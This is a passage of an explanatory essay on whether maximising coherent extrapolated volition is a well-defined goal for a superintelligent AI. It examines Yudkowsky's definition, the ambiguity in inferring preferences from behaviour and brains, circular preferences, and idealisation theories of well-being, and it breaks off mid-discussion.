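# Whether maximising coherent extrapolated volition is a well-defined goal

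## What coherent extrapolated volition asks for, and what a well-defined goal requires

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed CEV in 2004 as an account of "Friendliness", his word for what a safe superintelligence should try to do.

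Yudkowsky proposed the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) because he distrusted goals that programmers write by hand. He warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He thought lists of moral principles were little better, since human psychology has hundreds of drives and a list of ten principles leaves out the rest. Instead, he wanted the AI to learn what people care about by studying them, and to correct for their mistakes about what they care about.

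Critics have doubted that "maximise CEV" names a goal at all. "CEV" might describe nothing, like "the largest whole number", or fit many things at once, like "the town on the river". Whether it has either problem is a separate question from whether its results would be good or whether anyone could get an AI to adopt it.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *volition* was for box B all along, because volition is what a person would want if they were not mistaken, rather than what they now choose or request.

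He gives four ways of saying what went wrong. Opening box A would disappoint Fred. Fred would later wish he had picked B. Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", and named A only because he guessed the diamond was there. Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Because Fred has one clear aim and one false belief, all four lead to box B, and it doesn't matter which of them defines volition. In other cases they can disagree. A gambler might love every night at the casino, bitterly regret those nights at sixty, and still choose them today with full knowledge of the regret. His happiness and his informed choice favour the casino, but his hindsight counts against it.

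Nobody can observe Fred's volition directly, so anyone who wants to know it needs a procedure for working it out, which Yudkowsky calls the *dynamic*. The dynamic takes in facts about Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, along with whatever else the AI knows, such as where the diamond is. It then extrapolates, working out what Fred would want under better conditions of knowledge, thought and character. Yudkowsky admits that this step is, for now, "something complicated". He also points out that a program doesn't extrapolate volition just because its programmer calls it a volition-extrapolating dynamic. The program could, for example, imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and decode the waving of the leaves.

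A harder case than the boxes is to ask Fred what the code of a Friendly AI should look like, when Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. He would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky concedes that different possible future versions of Fred would write different code, and probably different AIs. He adds that today's Fred, who has no idea what a paperclip is, would still not want an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips. Much of the later argument over CEV is about how much the proposal can achieve with coarse, mostly negative answers like this one.

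### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky defines CEV in one long sentence that he himself describes as poetic, and then explains it phrase by phrase.

- "Knew more" covers Fred and the diamond. Correct his belief about the boxes and his request changes.
- "Thought faster" covers better solutions to the same problem. A person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, see and prefer a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky "arbitrarily" stretches the phrase to include thinking smarter, for instance with more neurons.
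- "Were more the people we wished we were" deals with wants that a person disowns. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people. A look inside his mind shows that he hates Steve, that the rest is rationalisation, and that he believes hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
- "Had grown up farther together" puts people back in company. The dynamic should model how they would influence one another, and not what each would become alone in a padded cell.
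- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" tells the AI to keep options open wherever humanity's future course is unpredictable.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" concerns agreement between people. This is no simple majority vote: a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one of 60%.
- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people decide which of their desires count. The dynamic asks whether Fred wants a given desire included before it asks what Fred's volition is.
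- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the dynamic to rewrite or replace itself.

The phrases about knowledge, thought, character and company specify how the people are to be changed, and those about converging and cohering specify which of the changed people's wishes to keep. The last two phrases make the procedure depend on its own results, and Yudkowsky was still looking for an order of steps that would keep this from becoming an infinite recursion.

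Three further terms describe how an extrapolation can go well or badly. *Spread* is the degree to which a person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable or has several possible outcomes, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At short distance, the person would readily agree. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, but the answer would then look obvious. At long distance, their present self would find the answer incomprehensible.

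*Coherence* is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, when those volitions are free of muddle and spread on the point in question and the agreement is not countered by strong disagreement. The AI needs more coherence to steer humanity into a particular future than to prevent one. In Yudkowsky's example, humanity's distant future selves have an 80% probability of treasuring cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

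He called spread, muddle and distance "ad hoc" and expected to replace them with something more principled. He also described the variables behind coherence as quantitative, but gave no unit for the strength of a wish and no rule for weighing that strength against the number of people who share the wish. A reader can learn from these terms what sort of thing to measure, but a programmer could not yet use them to measure it.

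Yudkowsky later restated CEV in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, and the changes suggest how loose the original clauses are. He asks what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly, with better self-control or a better ability to modify themselves. The original phrase "knew more" didn't specify how much more, while the restatement specifies "everything the AI knew". He also omits the condition about growing up together. These are two *construals* of CEV, or ways of making its loose terms more precise, by the same author, and neither text shows that they would yield the same instructions.

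### Three readings of the goal

People who discuss CEV have at least three different goals in mind, and the objection bears on each of them differently.

On the *maximising* reading, extrapolation produces a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The AI then acts to make that number as high as it can. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki page on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, last edited in April 2026, supports this reading. It says that the result of the extrapolation would serve to "generate the AI's utility function".

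On the *agreement* reading, the AI acts only where extrapolated wishes coincide. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but never agree about pizza toppings. The AI would then prevent the first and leave the second alone. In a remark on the same wiki page, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the AI should act on whichever parts of extrapolated volitions are coherent, without assuming that all of them will be.

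The third reading treats CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure used only to determine what code people would want run, according to humanity's extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky describes its purpose as "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". The answer might be a better way of extrapolating volition, a legislature, or no kind of Friendly AI at all.

"Maximise CEV" presupposes the maximising reading, which has the least support in Yudkowsky's own texts. In 2004 he used a utility function to illustrate how much a list of ten principles would miss, but wrote in the same passage that human psychology does not run on utility functions. Asked whether CEV should maximise or *satisfice* (settle for an option that is good enough), he guessed that people would want it to satisfice, giving civilisation "emergency first aid" and leaving the rest to them. He comes closest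 to the maximising reading in a theory of ethics that has its own page on LessWrong. On that theory, asking what is right means asking for the result of a "logical function over possible states of the world". This has the form of a utility function, but the page is about the meaning of "right" and refers readers elsewhere for what an AI should be built to do.

The other two readings both have good textual support, and Yudkowsky moves from one to the other in the 2004 paper. He first wrote rules for how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. Two days later he decided that he had confused a starting procedure with a pleasant world for people to live in under CEV's care. He now thought the rules about agreement belonged mainly to the second, because a starting procedure that demands compromise at every step makes it too hard for humanity to leap to something better. He left the correction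 in the text with the exclamation "This essay is already obsolete!" The passage does not disavow CEV as a whole, though some later readers have taken it that way. His later statements give agreement more weight again. On Arbital, the AI does what people would want "to whatever extent" most of them would predictably want the same.

So an argument showing only that there is nothing to maximise would not refute most of what Yudkowsky proposed. However, the agreement reading still needs facts about what each person would want, because otherwise there would be nothing to compare, and the initial dynamic reading needs a starting procedure that already works.

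### Where the proposal stands

Yudkowsky has not withdrawn CEV, but he now recommends it for a project's second AI at the earliest. The first should be a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out limited jobs. On Arbital, he presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence for people who are extremely confident that they can align it, that is, get it to pursue the goal they intend, even when that goal is very complicated. His reasons for delaying CEV include its open-ended mission and recursive definition. Even terms such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" also seem to him complicated and value-laden, which bears directly on whether the goal is well defined. Programmers might therefore first have to build an AI that can learn what people mean and then explain CEV to it. The same text is on LessWrong as Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment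 target)*, last updated in August 2023.

He returned to the subject with Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Aligned to whom?*, an undated page of the book's online supplement. They call CEV "our own stab" at the question of whose values a superintelligence should serve. Their *extrapolation base*, the set of beings whose volitions go into the procedure, is all living humans. They think this is the obvious choice for people who disagree to settle on, though they do not claim that it is ideal. This is again the agreement reading, in which the AI would look for places where people would converge, and for shared principles to fall back on where moral disagreement is fundamental. It need only solve enough problems to avoid a catastrophically bad result.

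Soares and Yudkowsky also consider the topic a distraction for now, because nobody can yet aim a superintelligence at any chosen goal and they want governments to halt its development. They concede that CEV may be the wrong approach "for some reason". Neither this page nor the Arbital page gives a more exact definition than the one from 2004.

### The strong and the weak objection

The strong form of the objection is that no possible goal fits the definition. Its clauses might conflict. For a monk whose deepest wish is to be a simpler man who knows less of the world, "knew more" and "were more the people we wished we were" require opposite changes, and the definition does not settle which has priority. Or each person's extrapolation might succeed, but the results have nothing in common. Yudkowsky accepts that this second outcome is possible. The dynamic would then output that humanity does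 not want anything in the relevant sense, and he insists that programmers must not force an answer out of it. The attempt should "fail visibly and safely". In that case, there would be a definite answer to what humanity wants, but the AI would have no goal.

The weak form of the objection is that the definition fits several conflicting goals, any of which an AI could pursue, and does not choose between them. Yudkowsky partly accepts this too. He allowed that different satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and his response was "okay. Whatever", so long as people end up somewhere nice to live. That is reasonable for someone who would accept any of several good futures, but it relies on a judgement of niceness from outside the procedure, and CEV was supposed to spare the programmers that kind of judgement. How serious the weak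 objection is depends on how much the candidate goals differ. If all of them rule out the paperclips and differ only over details, little is lost.

Yudkowsky wrote that the problems he was still working on "may be impossible or ill-defined", and he did not intend to trust any design until he saw it work. He argued that nobody can start from nothing, so asking what humanity wants requires a first procedure that is "well-defined in an engineering sense" and good enough to answer extremely complex questions. Programmers could tinker with this procedure for years, and it need not be perfect. On Arbital, he similarly says that people who would simply tell an AI to do what is right have to supply a computable question, not just the word "right".

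He does not spell out the engineering sense, but it most naturally means a program that runs and returns an output for whatever facts it receives. The potted-plant program meets that standard, since it turns a brain scan into leaf movements and leaf movements into instructions, but it has no claim to have found Fred's volition. Some program could clearly be named "CEV", but the difficulty is whether the definition is specific enough to distinguish the programs that deserve the name from those that do not.

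### A test for a well-posed problem

Mathematicians call a problem *well-posed* if it has a solution (existence), has only one (uniqueness), and has a solution that does not jump when the inputs change slightly (stability). The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard formulated this test in the early twentieth century for the differential equations of physics. Among the real numbers, x² = −1 fails on existence and x² = 4 fails on uniqueness. Using a metal bar's current temperatures to calculate how heat was distributed along it an hour ago fails on stability, because two sets of readings too close for any thermometer to tell apart can imply very different past temperatures.

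Judging CEV by Hadamard's test is this reference's own choice. Yudkowsky does not use the test, and his tolerance for several endpoints suggests that he would not insist on uniqueness. The test is useful because it separates objections that are often confused. The strong objection denies existence and the weak one denies uniqueness. Stability is a separate concern, because any brain scan contains small errors. If those errors can change which future the goal favours, the goal gives an AI little guidance, even if it has exactly one answer on perfect data. What the test requires depends on how CEV is interpreted.

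| Reading | Existence | Uniqueness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | The extrapolated wishes yield a utility function, and some available outcome scores highest | Acceptable construals rank outcomes alike | Small errors about people do not change the chosen future drastically |
| Agreement | At least one wish is shared strongly enough to act on | Acceptable construals pick out the same shared wishes | The list of shared wishes survives small errors |
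| Initial dynamic | Extrapolated humanity would name some code to run | It would name one, or several that it finds equally good | Slightly different starting procedures lead to similar code |

A goal can meet all these requirements and still be impossible to compute or to infer from the available evidence. Whether a given computer program will eventually stop has exactly one right answer, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method finds that answer in every case. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, but no surviving evidence reveals it. Showing that CEV is uncomputable, or that no AI could gather enough data to infer it, would therefore not show that it is ill-defined.

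Yudkowsky uses the single term "spread" for outcomes that depend on quantum chance, outcomes that are already fixed but unknown, and outcomes that are too laborious to calculate. In the last two cases there is still a single right answer. Quantum chance leaves no single outcome, but "a 30% chance of wanting a banana" is still a definite thing to report, and Yudkowsky asks the AI for a range of possibilities anyway. He hoped to set up the question so that what remained would be "a question of simple fact", a matter of predicting people well.

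Caesar's hairs could once have been counted, so their number was definite, but Fred's volition may not be. If two accounts of what Fred wants fit every fact about his brain and behaviour equally well, there may be no further fact that makes either one right. The question of what Fred wants would then be *indeterminate*, with no answer to discover however much data the AI collects.

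## Whether a person's behaviour and brain fix what that person wants

CEV starts from what people want now. Yudkowsky tells his readers that Fred wants a diamond, but an AI would have to infer this from Fred's behaviour and, if it had a scan, from his brain activity. If the facts about Fred don't settle what he wants, CEV has either nothing to extrapolate or several things.

### What choices reveal about someone who chooses well

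Economists and computer scientists both infer what people want from their choices. In the computer scientists' version, inverse reinforcement learning, they take a record of what someone did in each situation and look for the reward function behind it, a rule that scores every action in every situation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they share an obstacle, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour even when the person chooses well.

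Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no choice. A worse kind works as follows. Take any reward r(s, a) for doing action a in situation s, pick any function h that gives each situation a number, and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the situations that might come next, and β is the discount on later rewards. The h terms cancel from one step to the next, so someone pursuing r′ behaves exactly like someone pursuing r.

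Suppose Fred, who does not discount the future, walks to a shop and buys a diamond. Buying it might be worth 10 to him, with nothing else mattering. Or setting out might be worth 5, buying might be worth 5, and turning back might cost him 5. He would walk to the shop in either case. But if the road were closed so that anyone who set out ended up back at home, Fred would have no reason to leave the house in the first case, while in the second he would set out again and again.

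This difficulty directly affects extrapolation. In these models, a person's beliefs about what leads to what are a separate input, which "knew more" would change. Two rewards that fit today's Fred equally well can predict different choices for a better-informed Fred. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that no amount of data of the same kind removes the ambiguity, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a much wider class of situations and actions.

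One remedy is to observe the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, which can determine the reward up to an added constant. Economists more often assume the value of one option in advance. A study of people who read serial fiction, for example, sets the value of giving up on the story at zero. Rawat and Rust call such assumptions "far from innocuous", because a wrong one still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but gives wrong predictions about new situations. They also report that some predictions are the same under every reward that fits. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly seeks a reward that preserves how players respond to each other, rather than the exact reward. That might be enough for the coarse answers Yudkowsky cares about most. For example, we don't need to know which reward is Fred's if he avoids the paperclips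 under every reward that fits him.

All this assumes that people choose well, apart from some random noise. CEV cannot assume that, since it exists to correct people's mistakes.

### One policy and any want at all

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption. It models a person using three objects. The *policy*, π, lists what the person would do in every possible situation. The *reward*, R, scores actions between −1 and 1. The *planner*, p, turns a reward into a policy, and contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person if p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so the observer can predict the person perfectly and has nothing left to learn by watching.

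Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Whatever the AI does, its shortfall will be at least half the worst possible under some reward that it cannot rule out.

Most of these pairs are absurd, but some of the absurd ones are simple. The indifferent planner produces π from a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and is paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Every sensible pair (p, R) also has a mirror image (−p, −R), in which a planner that gets everything backwards is paired with the opposite reward. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same.

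Fred asks for box A, but if someone tells him that the diamond is in box B, he asks for B instead. Four accounts of what Fred wants fit this behaviour.

| Account | What Fred wants | How he chooses | Which box helps him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | The diamond | Sensibly, from a false belief that it is in A | B |
| Mirror image | To avoid the diamond | He picks what he expects to serve him worst, from the same false belief | A, which is empty |
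| Greedy | To make whatever request he makes | Perfectly | Neither, since asking was all he wanted |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By reflex | Neither |

Yudkowsky gives four signs that Fred's volition was for B: his disappointed face, his later complaints, his talk of "the box containing the diamond" and the choice he would make if informed. These signs don't distinguish between these accounts, because they are all things Fred does or would do, and so are already part of his policy. The mirror-image Fred is bad at showing his feelings as well as at choosing boxes, so he looks glum over the empty box even though he wanted it.

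*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) gives a less contrived case. Someone bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. Before each bid the auctioneer mentions a random number, and the bid moves towards it. That may be anchoring bias, in which irrelevant numbers influence people's estimates, or the bidder may enjoy naming numbers close to ones they have just heard. The auctioneer also describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". A bidder who prefers dark chocolate but is swayed strongly enough by these words bids like someone who prefers milk. Armstrong counts six combinations of bias and preference that give identical bids but differ in which chocolate the bidder prefers.

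More experiments would not rule out the account in which the bidder enjoys naming numbers close to the random one. If the bidder could choose the random number, one with that pleasure would pick a low number so they could bid low, while one who knows about their own anchoring bias would pick the number they already meant to bid. But the experimenter could always explain the second choice by adding another odd pleasure to the first account. This seems like cheating only to someone who already believes that people mostly want money and don't have such odd pleasures. Armstrong thinks those beliefs are true, but argues that the AI doesn't get them from the data.

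### Why the simplest explanation is not the intended one

Any evidence fits countless theories, and scientists choose between them by preferring simple ones. For example, they reject the theory that invisible angels push the planets around because a simpler theory explains the same motions. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple theories does not help in a case like Fred's, which makes it more worrying than the ordinary problem.

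They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward produces the policy, and this step adds little code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent and greedy pairs add only a little code to the policy, so they are close to that minimum. A mirror image adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original pair. Choosing the simplest pair therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

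Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes only the prices, while the intended pair must also divide each price into preference and error. Their claim about length is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list "limits on preference deduction" as proven, which is fair for the first theorem and the mirror image but overstates the support for the conjecture. Even without the conjecture, the mirror image is enough to show that simplicity can't single out the intended pair.

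Program length depends on the programming language, which is a weak point in the argument. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann reply by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which steps like flipping a sign are short, and that restriction seems hard to object to. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't make simplicity pick out the intended pair either. Neither does requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex, because one can build a hybrid Fred who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

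Armstrong later gave a shorter version of the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does, so the rest must come from something other than behaviour. One reader objected that human behaviour contains a great deal of information. It does, but the hypothesis that people always do exactly what they want accounts for all of it, more simply than any explanation that includes biases.

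Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing information *normative assumptions*. These concern which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and no observation can supply them. People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share such assumptions. One such assumption, that wanting something tends to make a person bring it about, seems to be part of what the word "want" means. It rules out both the mirror-image Fred and the indifferent Fred, and anyone who rejects it is probably using "want" to mean something else.

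It doesn't settle how much of the chocolate bidder's behaviour is bias, and people disagree on questions like that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, people gave different answers about which choices between gambles were rational, and some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument. Question order can also change what people say about their values, so an AI can't just ask Fred which of his desires are mistakes. Behaviour and the brain therefore seem to fix the sign of a want, but not the border between wants and mistakes, which CEV needs before it can correct anything.

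### Reading the brain

Yudkowsky allowed the dynamic a complete readout of Fred's brain, and two people who behave alike may work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example. Alice is playing poker with a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win big, and has judged from his manner that he has the better hand. The call fits both rewards, though they are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which reward she had. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, and the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half.

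This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and neurons aren't labelled with what they represent. In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong separates three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is the policy. *White-box* knowledge is the algorithm, including which parts feed into which. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels for each part's role, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". CEV needs structured white-box knowledge, but a perfect brain scan provides only white-box knowledge.

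According to Armstrong, simplicity is a good guide from the first level to the second but fails again from the second to the third. One can tag nearly the whole brain as "action selector" and shrink the beliefs and preferences to bits of wiring that pass signals along. This tagging is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't require specifying where one module ends and the next begins. It also reads Fred as indifferent again, now with full anatomical detail. The mirror-image reading remains possible too, because a circuit that scores the options and acts on the highest score can be tagged as "liking" and "pursuit", or equally as "disliking" and "perversity".

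Armstrong proposes adding assumptions about preferences until only something that is clearly a preference fits them. For example, preferences change more slowly than beliefs, sudden changes in them accompany personal crises, and red faces and shouting are signs of anger. Someone has to supply these assumptions, but each one rules out many silly taggings. In his optimistic scenario, an AI needs only a few of them to learn how humans interpret each other and tag the brain accordingly. In his pessimistic scenario, beliefs, preferences and biases are so tangled that even extensive examples don't separate them. He doesn't claim to know which is right. An AI that already understands human concepts might, he suggests, need only an instruction such as to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true, but that would still be an assumption from outside Fred's brain.

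One commenter on the post raised a more radical doubt, that preferences may not be part of the algorithm at all and may exist only as something onlookers infer about it. Armstrong's own view is similar. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he compares attributing preferences with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a thing as an agent in order to predict it. If that is correct, what Fred wants depends partly on how some group of people would interpret him, and the definition of CEV would have to specify which people. Another commenter thought that the split between goals and everything else is too useful for an AI to miss. When two hockey teams change ends, it is much easier to describe what happens next if you separate what each team is trying to do from how it plays. This is a good reason to expect some such split, but the mirror-image split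 predicts the second period just as well.

Recent research has mostly replaced some assumptions with others. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) claims to recover the values behind a choice in fine detail from the choice itself, but it assumes a model of how values produce choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from rewards to an agent's whole model of the world, which behaviour also only partly determines. Fred's belief about the boxes is then as hidden as his desire. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) says that eliciting preferences "effectively requires a theory of value".

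The most encouraging work for CEV is *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), which argues that people's values have a rational structure, so an observer can infer some of them from others. Someone who sees Miriam getting a flu shot can infer that she values being vaccinated, and therefore that she values not having the flu. By the same reasoning, people's attitude to large-scale catastrophes should be easy to infer. Each step assumes that Miriam chooses means that suit her ends. This is a normative assumption, but a mild one, and it may be enough to rule out the paperclips.

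*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes that the brain produces a "preference" on the spot, by completing a pattern from memories, social setting and sense of identity. On this theory, people have no fixed preferences to discover. The argument for it is itself an appeal to Occam's razor, since one mechanism replaces the assumptions of a built-in maximiser and a separate utility function for every context. That appeal succeeds only if the theory explains everything that preference-based theories explain, which is a large claim. If it does, Fred's brain may fix what he would want in each setting, but the question "what does Fred want?" has no answer until someone specifies a setting.

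### Preferring in a circle

Even with every tag in place, a person's wants may conflict. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experimenters can produce such circular preferences by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. No utility function fits these preferences, because the number it assigned to onions would have to be higher than itself.

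Yudkowsky thinks that such a person is still perfectly possible to help, and gives four ways:

- Give them the topping they would pick if they had to choose among all three at once.
- Measure how much they would enjoy each pizza, in terms of neurotransmitters, and give them the most enjoyable.
- Let them choose their own toppings, and concentrate on making sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.
- Work out what they would ask for after learning about circular preferences and about their own. If that varies wildly with how one explains the concept, go back to one of the other three.

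These are not one definition. Suppose that the person would pick onions from the three, would enjoy mushrooms most, and would ask for pineapple after the explanation. The first, second and fourth ways then give three different pizzas, and the third gives no particular pizza at all. The fourth includes a fallback for unstable answers but doesn't say which of the other three to fall back on. (Whether the order in which someone reflects can change the result is a question about idealising people, and comes next.)

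Yudkowsky's list of unhelpful responses includes giving a vegetarian the pepperoni that would taste best to them. If enjoyment were the whole standard, as in the second way, pepperoni would be the right answer. So something other than pleasure, presumably respect for the vegetarian's decision about meat, limits when the measurement of pleasure applies.

The circle may not be a mistake. Someone could care about the comparison itself, so that onions chosen over pineapple differ for them from onions turned down for mushrooms. If those count as different outcomes, a utility function fits after all. Whether they should again depends on what the person wants and what is an error, and we can't tell that from the choices alone.

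The four ways share a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. All four rank safe pizza above poisoned pizza, but together they leave the toppings unranked. An AI on the agreement reading of CEV could act on this partial order. An AI that must maximise a utility function also needs the toppings ranked, or at least declared equal, so it would have to choose one of the four ways or some mixture of them. Yudkowsky reports that CEV's advocates claim anyone who semi-formalises the mental procedure behind such helpful answers will end up at CEV. The pizza example suggests that more than one procedure is behind these answers. Groups can also have circular preferences even when each member is consistent, though for a different reason.

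### Häggström's contradiction

Circular preferences among pizza toppings do little harm, but they would be more serious among the things that matter most to a person. Readers often encounter the suggestion that human values are like this through *Superintelligence 23*, a session of LessWrong's reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The suggestion comes from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who commented on the same book in *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (2014). He accepted that any value system can be modified into a coherent one, but worried that some, perhaps including human values, might lose their most central tenets in the process.

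His example starts from a future in which people lie in bed on life support, with electrodes giving them constant pleasure. He thinks nearly everyone finds this future unacceptable because nobody in it has anything to strive for. In a future F1 where people do have something to strive for, something is missing from their lives. F2 is the same future with the missing thing supplied. It is better than F1 "almost by definition", since otherwise the thing was not worth striving for. If people in F2 still have something to strive for, there is an even better F3. This series may soon lead back to the beds and electrodes, in which case no future is good enough.

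The argument has the same form as the pizza preferences, because each future is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first. One participant in the *Superintelligence 23* discussion said the fault lies in the word "better", which means having more to strive for at the first step and less at the second. The step from F1 to F2 is also weaker than it looks, since a runner striving to finish a marathon does not want a lift to the finishing line. A reader of Häggström's blog similarly suggested, in Swedish, that what is good for people may be a whole sequence of finding a goal, meeting obstacles, overcoming them and looking back on how one has grown. The reader conceded that a richer theory of the good like this would be harder to put into an AI safely.

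On that view, people value getting what they strive for, as long as the striving remains. Someone could object that this weakens one of the two original values, and the definition of CEV contains no test for which values are too central to weaken. So Häggström's general claim remains open, but his example does little to establish it. He said he didn't know how serious the problem was and that there might be a way around it. He also saw that a contradiction of this kind would spoil any serious attempt to plan a long-term future in line with human values, with or without a superintelligence. That makes it a poor reason to prefer another plan to CEV, though it doesn't make CEV any better defined.

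Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that if people's extrapolated volitions generally failed to cohere, the programmers would probably have picked "a silly way to construe" volition. If a procedure found no coherent sense in which people want to avoid a paperclip-making AI, he would suspect the procedure. This is persuasive for paperclips, where everyone is already sure of the answer, but less so for the highest human goods, where nobody knows the right answer and a contradictory output might be accurate. Yudkowsky also warns against trying new definitions until one passes, because after a dozen attempts, the first to pass would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

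### Creatures with no wish about their own extrapolation

The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" presupposes someone who has wishes about their own wishes. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, with about three hundred neurons, has none. One response is that a worm is not the kind of thing that can have a CEV. Another is that the clause can be ignored for a worm, because its aims hardly change and so its extrapolated volition is whatever it wants now.

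The second response assumes that the worm wants something definite now. When a simple animal sneezes, is it trying to expel germs or just to clear its airways? A small fish in its natural habitat behaves much as if it were pursuing survival, but in a tank it does things that get it killed. One could count only behaviour in the habitat where a species evolved as evidence of its aims. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a similar idea for humans, which is to treat biases as sensible behaviour for an ancestral environment. They object that this would assume people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, when they are not.

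The clause is a problem for humans too. Yudkowsky and Soares's extrapolation base is all living humans, including newborn babies, and a newborn, like a worm, has no opinion about how it should be extrapolated. Unlike the worm, it would form such opinions as it grew up, but they would depend on who raised it.

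## Whether idealising one person gives a single answer

Even if the AI knows what Fred wants today, it must still work out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished he were. Philosophers proposed similar definitions of what is good for a person long before CEV. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. John Rawls, Richard Brandt, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton developed versions of this idea in the 1970s and 1980s.

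In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes the usual way of idealising a person, which he calls the full information account. On this account, what is good for someone depends on what she would prefer if she knew more about the world and about what her options would be like. The added information matters because people can want or reject things out of ignorance. A woman may be desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who doesn't want pineapple may never have tasted it. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of these theories to two intuitions: that a person's good must be linked to what moves her, and that her informed motives are better than her uninformed ones. CEV relies on both intuitions, so objections to these theories may also apply to CEV.

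### Whether one mind can know what every life is like

Some of the information Fred needs is about what it is like to live a certain way. Suppose he could become a fisherman on a remote island or a surgeon in a large city. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable, partly because of choices like this one. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, ask which of Sobel's objections also apply to CEV. They reply that the objections rest on two claims, that nobody can evaluate certain lives without having lived them and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

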